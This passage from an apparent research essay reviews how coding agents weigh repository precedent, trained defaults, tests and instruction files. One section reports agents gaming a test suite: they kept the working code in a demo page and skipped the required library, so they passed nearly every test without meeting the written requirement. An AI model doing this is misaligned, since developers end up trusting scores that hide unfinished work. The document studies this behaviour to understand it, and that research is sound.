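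Flipped labels can test whether a model will follow a consistent rule that contradicts its default, which random labels can't do because they contain no such rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) labeled every positive review in the examples "negative" and vice versa, then scored the models' answers against the original labels. A model that ignored the examples would still score well, while one that followed them perfectly would score close to zero. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models' scores barely changed. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing, as if the examples had removed the default without replacing it with the new rule.

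Wei and colleagues also compared Google's PaLM models with versions trained further to follow instructions. The original models scored as low as 31%, but the instruction-trained ones never did worse than guessing. That result favors the view that training has already settled most choices.

All of those models are now obsolete, and the results of later flipped-label tests conflict. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot learn flipped labels at all, because they keep to the meanings that labels acquired in training. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested, including models with only 1.2 or 1.3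 billion parameters, could learn flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding the given text, so size is evidently not the only factor.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, studied prompts whose examples all have the same label. In one task, the prompt pairs short descriptions with an animal, such as "barks, fetches sticks" with "dog". Liu gave six open models eight examples labeled "cat" and then a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or less in every model, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got 42% right with seven "cat" examples and one "dog", but 0% when all eight were "cat".

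Giving a model examples with random labels does little harm to its performance, but giving every example the same label harms it severely. Liu argues that this is because a model treats the labels it has seen as the complete list of possible answers. He tested this with the nonsense labels foo, bar, vex, nit and orb. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu considers this inconsistent with Xie and colleagues' account, since a Bayesian learner should learn nothing about the task from varied nonsense labels.

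But "the answer is one of these odd words" is also a hypothesis, and it fits the examples well. The result counts against the theory only if the models' training included no such task.

Liu also found that the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B contained the right answer, but later layers replaced it with the label from the examples. A model's default answer can therefore still be present inside the network when the context determines the output.

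These recent experiments mostly use small open models, and Liu's main results come from models with no instruction training, so they can't show how a frontier model would treat precedent. The Flask experiment comes closer to testing this, and unanimous precedent reversed the agents' error handling in all 60 runs. That reversal was probably easier, because the agents had to swap one common idiom for another, whereas flipped labels require a model to use "positive" to mean its opposite.

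### Sudden switches between hypotheses

In the table, the probability of the repository's style rises from 0.21 to 0.71 between the third and fifth examples. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) observed even sharper changes in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*. They gave GPT-3.5 models a series of coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. The prompt said that the flips might come from a fair coin or from some non-random algorithm. Given only a few flips, the model continued with a random-looking sequence. Once the given series passed a certain length, the model abruptly began to repeat the pattern. When they asked GPT-3.5 whether a sequence was random, its answer changed just as suddenly, at a point that varied with the pattern.

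Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the model selects a hypothesis instead of averaging. A model that selects would predict from the most probable hypothesis alone. In the two-style example, it would build the reply directly in every run through the fourth example and raise the error in every run from the fifth, with no period of erratic behavior in between.

The coin flips are weak evidence for selection, however. Each flip that fits the repeating pattern has a probability of 1 under the pattern and one half under a fair coin, so it doubles the odds in favor of the pattern. Six such flips move the odds from 8 to 1 against the pattern to 8 to 1 in its favor. Over a sequence of several dozen flips, that shift would look sudden even in a model that averages.

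A later study fits a formula to such curves. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the log odds of a concept after $N$ examples as

$$\log \text{odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the starting log odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less than the one before. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 question-and-answer pairs that fit a personality it doesn't normally display, such as a moral nihilist's. Its probability of answering in character followed the S-shaped curve that the formula implies. A fuller version, which also covers direct changes to the model's activations, predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. The same approach worked for sentiment labels with swapped meanings.

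The diminishing returns make a large difference to the worked example, where each handler tripled the odds. If the first handler still triples them but $\alpha$ is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of the number of handlers, and the repository's style becomes the more likely one after 18 examples instead of five. Most repositories don't have 18 examples of any particular choice, and an agent might not open all of them in a repository that does.

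More complicated conventions may need even more evidence. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar formula in which the starting log odds fall as a hypothesis becomes more complex. If models penalize complexity this way, a model would need more examples to infer a rule like "raise an error for a missing task but return an empty list for a missing project" than to infer "always raise an error". A model that only copied recent tokens would show no such penalty, so the size of the penalty is a way to tell copying from inference.

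### When more context reduces ambiguity

It seems obvious that more context should make a task clearer. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, work out when it does. They define the ambiguity of a prompt $x$ as the probability that its most likely task is not the right one:

$$\mathcal{A}(x) = 1 - \max_\theta\, q(\theta \mid x)$$

They then prove that adding text never increases ambiguity on average, where the average is over the continuations that the distribution itself makes likely. The result may therefore not hold for a developer's particular repository, which is far from an average case if its style has a prior probability of 0.01.

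The guarantee holds for a specific piece of added text only if the most likely task is the same before and after the addition, and the new text is at least as probable under that task as under any other. The worked example fails the second condition from the first handler on, because a handler that raises `NotFound` is three times as probable under the repository's style as under the default. Ambiguity therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.45 over the first four handlers, then falls to 0.29 at the fifth, when the repository's style becomes more likely than the default.

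Jiao and colleagues also prove that the error due to ambiguity can shrink exponentially as examples accumulate, provided each example is clear enough to outweigh any imbalance in the prior. With a prior as lopsided as 99 to 1, a single example would have to leave all rival tasks combined with odds of less than about 1 to 99. The theorem also assumes that the most likely task is already the right one, both for the request alone and for each example alone. It therefore explains how examples make a model more certain of a correct guess, but does not guarantee that they will overturn a wrong one. Existing code has to overturn the model's guess whenever a house style departs from the model's default. Xie and colleagues' theorem covers that case, but only in the limit of infinitely many examples.

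### How much a context contributes to an output

Since entropy can stay the same while behavior reverses, it would help to have a number that registers the reversal. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, defines one. For a model that answers without thinking first, the value of a prompt $p$ for an output $z$ is

$$\text{Val}(p; z) = \log_2 \frac{P(z \mid p)}{P(z)}$$

A value of $b$ bits means that the prompt makes the output $2^b$ times as likely. In the worked example, seven handlers raise the probability of `NotFound` from 0.01 to 0.96, so they are worth about 6.6 bits for that choice. The first handler alone is worth about 1.6 bits, even though it makes the model's output more variable. The seven handlers make building the reply directly less likely, so their value for that choice is negative, about −4.5 bits.

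Someone must specify which output $z$ is before any of this can be calculated. The old handlers count 4.5 bits against the code the maintainers want if the maintainers have abandoned `NotFound`, and 6.6 bits in its favor if they haven't.

Most current models think before they answer, so a good hint may save them work without changing the final answer much. To account for this, Pass adds the logarithm of the computation spent thinking to the improbability of the output, chooses the best point to stop thinking, and takes the median over many runs. A prompt worth $b$ bits then cuts the computation typically needed to reproduce the output by a factor of $2^b$. If an agent needs 4,000 tokens of computation to reproduce a handler from scratch and 500 after reading an existing one, the existing handler is worth 3 bits.

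The measure also counts trivial details. If $z$ is the exact text of a program, supplying its variable names adds bits to a prompt's score. Pass recommends scoring a standard form of the output where possible, or the result of an automatic checker where one exists.

### The order of the examples

In the two-style calculation, the order of the handlers doesn't affect the odds, because the same factors give the same product in any order. Real models, however, are often sensitive to order. Even on GINC, Xie and colleagues found that rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. They also found settings where a few examples led to lower accuracy than none, possibly because the unfamiliar prompt format initially interfered with the model's predictions.

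Statisticians call data exchangeable when its order carries no information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests for this using the martingale property, which exchangeability requires. Roughly, if a model extends the data with its own predictions, its later predictions should, on average, match its current ones. Systematic drift would mean the model was treating its own predictions as new evidence.

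Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that sensitivity to order adds a measurable amount of prediction error but doesn't refute the Bayesian account outright. The expected error from using one arbitrary order equals the error that remains after averaging the predictions over many orders, plus the error that averaging would remove. They trace the sensitivity to positional encoding, the part of a Transformer that represents each token's position.

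That defense works better for researchers than for developers. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found that their formula fits average behavior better than raw individual results. A coding agent opens the files in one order and writes one handler, so the developer gets a single result rather than an average. Two runs on the same repository can also differ because the agent read the files in a different order, and the table of odds doesn't include that variation.

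## The view that training has already settled most choices

Suppose that every endpoint in a repository builds its 404 reply directly, and an agent adds 60 more that do the same. If the agent's model builds the reply directly 99% of the time without any examples, it would have written nearly the same 60 endpoints in an empty repository. The existing code would have hardly affected the result, but the developer would probably conclude that the agent had copied the house style.

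On this view, training gives a model strong habits about names, libraries and error handling. Much existing code follows the same popular conventions that the model learned in training, so the two usually agree. Researchers can test this view by taking the existing code away. If the view is right, the outputs should stay about as uniform as they were.

### The branching factor

At each step, a language model could in principle pick any of the many thousands of tokens it knows, but it gives nearly all of them a negligible probability. To measure how many remain plausible, Yang and colleagues use the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. With entropy in bits, it is

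$$B = 2^{H(Y \mid x)/N}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $Y$ is the output, $N$ is the output's length in tokens, and $H$ is the entropy of the whole output. A model that chose evenly between two tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 2, and one with a 99–1 split at every step would have a branching factor of 1.06. (Yang and colleagues use natural logarithms and $e$ instead of 2, which gives the same $B$.)

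Nobody can add up the entropy over every possible output, so the researchers estimated it from 50 sampled outputs at a time. Before sampling each token, they discarded the least likely candidates, which together held about 10% of the probability. They mainly studied Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on five kinds of task: answering exam questions, writing text without using certain banned words, writing news, writing stories, and continuing strings of random tokens.

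### Before and after alignment training

Each Llama model comes in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, trained further to follow instructions and human preferences. Alignment training reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, but often by more at the start of an output, where it fell from about 12 to about 1.2 (from 3.6 bits per token to 0.26).

How a developer samples from the model hardly matters when it has so few plausible alternatives. On science and technology questions, moving from the default sampling settings to the most random ones cut accuracy by 19% for the base Llama-3-70B but only 3% for the aligned version.

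In most cases the branching factor also fell as the output got longer. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again, in both base and aligned models. So the decline seems to come from the model conditioning on its own output, while alignment training determines how low the branching factor starts and how fast it drops. An agent's earlier steps are part of its context, so this is a case of context narrowing a model's choices, although no developer wrote that context.

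In another experiment, Yang and colleagues let the base Llama-3-70B write answers, but a smaller aligned model supplied one word whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability. The smaller model was needed mostly early on, and the branching factor then fell quickly. Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment training mainly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contains. If a few words can have much the same effect without further training, a low branching factor doesn't prove that a model's weights have fixed its choices.

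A low average branching factor also allows more variation than it seems to. At a branching factor of 1.2, a 60-token handler has about 16 bits of entropy, equivalent to some 56,000 equally likely versions. The six two-way choices in the Flask example could account for at most 6 of those bits. The model might therefore make all six the same way every time and vary only its comments and variable names, or it might make each one at random with even odds. None of the main tasks involved writing code, so these results don't show which is closer to the truth for a coding agent.

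### Adding information to the prompt

Yang and colleagues also varied how much information the prompt contained, which bears on whether context narrows a model's choices. They changed the number of worked examples for the exam questions and the number of banned words for the banned-word task. For stories and news, they gave the model more or less of the plot or article, in steps of 25 or 15 words.

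Yang and colleagues expected more information in the prompt to lower the branching factor, but it had no consistent effect across tasks and models. Including more of a news article generally lowered the branching factor, while banning more words raised it, perhaps because prohibitions are hard for models to process. The amount of information mainly affected how high the branching factor started and how fast it fell, and outputs from longer and shorter prompts ended up at roughly the same level. When the researchers ranked the factors they varied, alignment training had by far the largest effect on every task.

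This is good evidence that more context doesn't always make a model more predictable, but much weaker evidence that context doesn't matter. Another 50 words of plot presumably change what happens in the story, but the branching factor would change only if the new story were more or less predictable than the old one. The added text also gave the model more information about its task, rather than examples of earlier work that contradicted one of its defaults, which is the case that matters for a house style.

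Their closest test of that case used a single step of a simulated agent's work. In one scenario, a robot is carrying a fragile package through a warehouse, and the model is told either that everything is going to plan or that a cart is blocking the corridor. The bad news raised the branching factor of the model's next response. The effect was smaller in more heavily aligned models, and occasionally close to zero. The first few contradicting handlers had a similar effect in the worked example with two house styles.

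### Libraries, languages and style

Studies of code show more directly which choices models make by default. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models tasks with no repository and no named library. The models ranged from Llama-3.2-3B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. Each model wrote the initial code for five new Python projects, 100 times per project.

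Some defaults were almost universal. All eight models used the SQLAlchemy library for a database project in at least 99% of responses, and all eight used Requests and BeautifulSoup for a web scraper every time. For a web server, six models used Flask in at least 98% of responses, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI in 48% and Flask in 39%. Other defaults differed between models. For distributed computing, Qwen-2.5-Coder always used Ray and Llama-3.2-3B always used Dask, so a developer who switched between them would get a different library for the same request.

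The same was true of programming languages. Twist and colleagues described five projects, such as a low-latency trading platform, for which they considered Python a poor choice. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust. They also asked the models to rank the best languages for each project. The top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 cases, so asking a model what it would choose is evidently a bad way to find out its defaults.

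Their finding of low library diversity may only reflect what the tasks required. Across 525 small Python tasks, each model used just 32 to 39 different libraries, but the reference solutions used only 34. A better sign of habit is that models used the numerical library NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it.

Models also seem to share a coding style. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, compared five models' versions of 230 Python functions from open-source projects with the human originals. Each model generated ten versions of each function, and 1,557 distinct programs passed the tests. All but 73 of these differed in style from the human version.

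After discarding programs that were wrong or padded despite passing the tests, Wang and colleagues sorted the remaining differences into 24 types, covering formatting, naming and comments, statement form, control flow, and fault handling. The models' styles were generally similar to each other, with some variation in formatting. Four of the five were base models, so alignment training can't explain the similarity, which more likely comes from the code they all learned from.

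Still, each function had only one human version to compare with. A second programmer might also have written it differently, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a machine habit. The projects had no specific style requirements, and the models could read at most 1,024 tokens of context. These conditions are good for observing defaults, but they provide little evidence of how a model would treat a project with firm conventions.

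### The same mistake in different programs

If models share habits, they may also share mistakes. N-version programming, an old idea in software engineering, makes this easy to test. Several teams write the same program independently, and a system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The vote is most useful if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

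Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, which each produced one program. The 48 programs that passed a 200-case screening then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

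Most of the faulty programs had errors in the same geometric calculation. The specification requires a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. This mistake occurred in all three languages and with several agent systems. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same system.

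This fits the idea that training gives different models the same habits, but it isn't strong evidence for it. The failures of Knight and Leveson's programmers also coincided, though they had no training corpus in common and only some had shared a university curriculum. A difficult or ambiguous specification can lead anyone to make the same error. Of the 48 agent programs, 27 had no failures, including every Codex program that passed the screening, so the mistake was far from inevitable.

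The experiment shows that agreement between agents can prove little. When Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, presumably because at least two of their members shared the circle mistake. Voting removes errors that only one program in a group makes, but not errors that most of the group shares. Because each configuration produced a single program, the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would make the same mistake on a second attempt.

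### Differences between runs of the same agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured repeated attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that check each fix. They tested every combination of three open models, two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop) and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on every issue, for 60,000 runs in total. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token. At zero, it should always pick the most likely one.

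An agent run repeatedly with the same setup solved 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of the issues in its best run than in its worst. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

The overall score shows little of the variation between runs. Even if all 500 issues were independent coin tosses, its standard deviation would be only about 2.2 points. The variation is clearer in the results for individual issues. With one of the scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of issues on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five, so the share of issues where success depended on the run was about 37%. For Devstral-2, a stronger model, it was about 27% with the other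 scaffold. Current frontier models may be steadier still, but these results don't cover them.

Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one case, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B, both at temperature zero, had to make the `Paginator` class work with Python's standard loops. Their reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one planned to "search for" the class and the other to "check" the source code. The first run searched one file, and later put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the issue.

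This is consistent with the finding that the branching factor falls as a model writes. The branching factor at a late position measures how predictable the next token is, given what that run has already written. Two runs that split at token 94 can each be highly predictable from then on and still produce different outputs. An agent may also open different files in each run, so an early difference in wording can change which precedents it reads.

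However, Bjarnason and colleagues scored whether the fix worked and said little about conventions. An agent could use the same variable names in ten runs but find the bug in only five of them. Training may well have settled how a model reports a missing task but not where it first looks for a bug.

Results can also be consistent but poor. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-NFI*, gave agents 188 maintenance tasks from real Python projects, such as improving documentation or error handling without changing what the code does. They ran eight combinations of agent and model five times each. Improvement scores for Codex, Claude Code and the three Aider combinations were fairly stable, averaging about 12 to 14 points with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4.

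The combination of mini-SWE-agent and GPT-4.1 was the most consistent. In each of the five runs, 98.4% of its outputs were valid Python, 4.8% of those passed the checks that the code still worked as before, and its improvement score was 0.0. Xue and colleagues rightly interpret this consistency as a sign of limited ability.

### When precedent contradicts the default

There is good evidence that models share strong defaults, so researchers should check what an agent does without examples in the repository before attributing its consistency to the repository. But almost all of this evidence comes from settings with little or no precedent. It therefore shows what models do by default, but not how much existing code can change that.

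A second model could have the same default as the one in the worked example with two house styles but respond more strongly to existing code. Each handler that raises `NotFound` would multiply its odds of using the repository's style by 300 instead of 3. In an empty repository, both models would build the reply directly 99% of the time, so no number of runs without precedent could distinguish them. After reading one such handler, the first model would raise the error 3% of the time and the second 75%.

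In the Flask experiment, precedent overrode a strong default. The agents chose the same default in 359 of 360 runs that had no precedent, but unanimous precedent reversed their error handling every time.

Cues much weaker than a whole repository may be enough to change which language a model uses. Twist and colleagues included a set of tasks called AixBench, whose reference solutions are in Java, and removed every task that named a programming language. Both Claude models used Python for at least 93% of tasks on most of the other task sets, but on AixBench both used Java more often than Python. Something in the remaining task descriptions apparently suggested Java.

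In real projects, agents also use a far wider range of libraries than the studies without a repository suggest. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that coding agents had proposed to 1,832 open-source repositories. In Python alone, the agents imported 948 different external libraries. Across the study's four languages, 21.8% of the proposals imported an external library, but only 1.3% added a new one to the project's list of dependencies, probably because agents mostly use what a project already has.

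That explanation is plausible but unproven. A large collection of different projects would contain many libraries even if each agent rigidly favored the same ones for each kind of work, and some of the requests may have named the library to use. Twist and Zhang point out that agents often struggle to install packages, so they may avoid new dependencies for practical reasons. Without runs on the same tasks in empty repositories for comparison, the pull requests can't show how often a project's existing libraries overrode an agent's default.

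## The view that only stated rules and automatic checks specify

A developer who can't tell whether an agent is following the repository or its own habits could decide to rely on neither. John Regehr, a computer scientist who builds tools for programmers, recommends roughly that. He has seen coding agents fix tricky bugs in real software and also write nonsense, so he suggests taking away every freedom an agent has to do part of the job badly.

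Regehr calls each of these a degree of freedom, meaning any aspect of the software that matters for its use and that nothing controls. He wants to control them with what he calls "executable oracles", which are programs that automatically judge whether an output is acceptable. Examples include test suites, type checkers, tools that measure speed, and fuzzers, which try huge numbers of random inputs. The agent runs the check, reads the error message and tries again.

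Executable checks fit Turner's definition of a specification better than old code does, because when code fails a test, somebody normally changes the code. If a seventh handler works differently from six old ones, that difference alone doesn't cause a failure.

### Two cases from compilers

Regehr's main example is Claude's C Compiler, a program Claude wrote to translate C code into machine code. It passed GCC's "torture test suite", a large collection of difficult tests, as well as other tests. It still had 34 miscompilation bugs, which make a compiled program behave differently from what its source code specifies. Regehr argues that Claude would have avoided those bugs if it had also used Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random test programs, while developing the compiler.

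The compiler also has elaborate optimizations that do very little to make the programs it compiles faster. Regehr would have given the agent a count of the instructions each compiled program executes, with GCC's unoptimized output as a baseline. He admits that this is speculation. The case shows that a big test suite can leave serious gaps, but nobody reran the project with the extra checks, so it doesn't show that better checks would have closed those gaps.

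He has firmer evidence from a task he tried himself. Compilers such as LLVM keep track of which bits of a number are certain to be 0 or 1, whatever input the program receives. For each operation they need a transfer function, which works out what is certain about the result from what is certain about the inputs. Here is the bitwise AND of two four-bit numbers, with a question mark for each unknown bit:

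$$1??0 \;\text{AND}\; 0?10 \;=\; 0??0$$

The outer bits of the result must be 0, because at least one input has a 0 in each of those places. The middle bits could be 0 or 1. A transfer function that always returned `????` would be sound, meaning it never marks an uncertain bit as certain, but it would be useless. One that returned `0000` here would look more precise but would be wrong whenever a middle bit was 1.

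Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote mediocre transfer functions on its own. Regehr then gave it tools that verified soundness and measured precision, and it wrote better ones than he had seen in LLVM or from his own group's automated search. A worthless function can easily satisfy either check alone, but it will then fail the other. He gave Codex no check on code length, and the functions came out fairly long.

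An agent that imitated LLVM's existing functions could hardly have produced this result, because it would have had no reason to improve on them. But scoring an agent on precision can reward it for code that nobody has written yet.

### What the checks don't reach

Regehr also describes JustHTML, a parser for web pages written in Python. Its author had an agent build it against a large existing test suite, and the agent worked itself into a corner with a poor software architecture. The author had to guide it through the restructuring by hand. Regehr knows of no good executable check for architecture, modularity or maintainability. He also lists:

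- duplicated or needlessly complex code, such as the elaborate concurrency control an agent once added for LLVM, which is single-threaded;
- the polish of a graphical interface;
- security flaws that a fuzzer might miss, such as misuse of a cryptography library.

Regehr concludes that code from the agents of early 2026 is generally unsuitable where these qualities matter. Models have improved since then, but the list is still useful because it includes much of what maintainers hope an agent will pick up from existing code. For interfaces, Regehr himself suggests telling the agent to mirror an existing one, which means relying on precedent.

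He may be too pessimistic about maintainability. *Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark of changes to existing code, pairs ordinary tests with checks on a program's structure. In one task, agents had to support addition for several numeric types. A solution with a separate function for each type passed every ordinary test but failed the structural check, because each new type would require another definition and a change to the library's interface. So a program can check a particular design decision if somebody has already worked out which decision matters.

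For now, a person probably has to write the checks. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gave agents written specifications for 165 open-source applications and asked them to write tests. The researchers then ran those tests on altered versions of the applications that each violated one requirement. The strongest agent's tests caught just over half of the violations.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

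An agent can also pass a good check and neglect the rest of the request. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table from one web framework in another. The working original was the specification. The instructions required a reusable library and explicitly ruled out a monolithic demo. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could use the researchers' 222 tests as they worked, seeing the names of failing tests but not the test code.

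The six runs without the tests produced real libraries that matched 148 to 189 of the 222 behaviors. The other 33 to 74 were missing or wrong, although the agent had a complete, running program with unambiguous behavior to work from. This is evidence against the idea that existing code is enough to specify an output, even when the developer tells the agent to match it.

With the tests available, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In the other run, the agent never used the tests and scored 161. But in seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, at least one of the four main parts of the library was missing or unused. The tests needed a demo page to run against, and the agents had put the working code there. One run ended with a single 1,758-line file and no library. Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem by disabling library code. In one run with a perfect score, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed.

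This partly supports Regehr, since the agents cut corners on a requirement that no test covered. But all six runs without the tests had met that requirement. Adding a strong check for one requirement apparently made the agents worse at meeting another that was only written down. Regehr would presumably add a second, opposing check, as with soundness and precision. Disabling the library and rerunning the tests would work. With only 18 runs of one task, it's hard to know how common the problem is.

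### Instruction files and solved tasks

Where no check exists, developers can at least write the rule down. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of popular GitHub repositories, 88.7% of those with instruction files include rules about the code and related files, and 85.4% include rules about workflow. About half include an instruction for the agent to verify its work before declaring it done.

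Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether instruction files help agents solve real issues in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written such files, and 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories had none. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent attempted every task once without an instruction file, once with a file written by a model and, where one existed, once with the developers' own file.

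| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points (p = 0.87) | +20% |
| Written by a model | 138 new tasks | −2 points (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| Written by developers | 138 new tasks | +2.4 points (p = 0.21) | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success rate was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. Many of the files contained overviews of the repository, but these didn't help agents reach the relevant code faster.

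The agents did act on the instruction files. They used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that difference may come from the projects themselves, since a project that mentions `uv` probably uses it, and its other files may point to it too. But even on the same tasks, agents used more of a project's own tools when they had the files, which, along with the extra testing and reading, helps explain the higher cost.

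An instruction file could specify a dozen choices that maintainers care about without changing the agent's success rate. Gloaguen and colleagues measured whether the agent had fixed the issue, and a rule about package managers has little to do with that. They reasonably recommend that developers include only what an agent can't already find in the repository.

### How reliably agents follow written rules

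The effect of a written rule is easier to isolate when no model would follow the rule by accident. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added a single rule to real instruction files for 86 tasks. The agent had to put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function it added or changed. They tried four wordings, running each task three times per wording, and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

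| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Order with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| "If you add or modify…" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| "Never add or modify… without" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

Another open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 1.5% with every wording. Tsuchida and colleagues used only one sentence for each style, so the differences may come from those particular sentences.

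An agent would almost never write this comment unprompted, so the one-line rule had a large effect on both Claude models, but it didn't make them consistent. If Opus 5 had a 78% chance of complying on each task, its entropy on that choice would be about 0.76 bits, up from nearly zero without the rule. The rule would then have changed the model's usual choice and made its behavior more variable, as a few contradicting handlers do in the worked example with two house styles.

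Records of real projects are harder to interpret. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made in 268 repositories with instruction files. It measured compliance with 2,053 individual instructions, each of which had a script that could check it and at least one relevant commit. Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none.

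That split could mean that agents obey some rules and ignore others, or that some instructions match what an agent would have done anyway. Nobody ran the same agents without the files, so the commits can't show how much of the compliance the files caused. There is also little evidence on each instruction, with a median of three relevant commits, although the split persisted among instructions with five or more.

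Rules also have to reach the agent's context. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied projects that restrict AI contributions. In 347 runs, unprompted agents opened the file containing the policy only 3.5% of the time. When the researchers showed them the rules, all the agents complied with requests to run a verification step or disclose that AI had done the work, but none reliably withdrew their contribution when a rule required it.

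Developers usually impose several requirements at once, which makes full compliance much rarer. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026), who did not run the Flask experiment, attached about eight constraints to each of 358 repository tasks. A typical constraint might limit which files the agent can edit, or tell it to reproduce the bug before fixing it and report the commands it ran. Some constraints were also related, for example by a required order or by which took priority in a conflict. Rule-based checks and a language model judged both the finished code and the record of the agent's work.

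Claude Opus 4.8 with Cline did best among 19 combinations of model and agent software. It met 70.1% of the single constraints and 63.7% of the relations, but it met all the constraints and relations in only 19.0% of tasks. If every task had eight constraints and it met each one independently with a probability of 0.70, it would meet all eight in about 6% of tasks. Its failures therefore seem to cluster in certain tasks, though tasks also differ in how many constraints they have.

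The 19.0% is a harsh measure because a missing line in a report counts as much as a broken public interface, and an agent that correctly breaks a low-priority constraint to meet a higher-priority one still fails the task. Zhu, Lei and colleagues also found large differences by type of constraint. Across the main set of 14 combinations, agents met 72.4% of constraints on dependencies and builds, but only 41.0% of those on reporting. In a closer analysis of three of the models, agents got required orderings right only 46.7% of the time. Many of these constraints concern how the agent works, and an agent could rarely learn from existing code that it should reproduce a bug before changing the source.

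### Turning an instruction file into checks

If agents follow written rules only some of the time, an obvious next step is to convert the rules into checks. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a system that does this automatically. The system first splits an instruction file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, because "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" doesn't apply to the whole project. A language model then rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own and sorts it by the kind of check it needs.

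1. For rules about commands, the system places a small program in front of the real tool. Microsoft's VS Code project forbids `npm run compile`, for example. When the agent types that command, the substitute blocks it and prints the rule.
2. For rules about code patterns, the system parses each file into a syntax tree and searches for violations. In VS Code, that would catch unnecessary parentheses around a function's only parameter.
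3. For rules about architecture, it builds a graph of which modules import which and looks for forbidden connections or misplaced files.
4. For design principles that depend on a programmer's intent, a language model judges the change, and the system issues a warning instead of blocking it.

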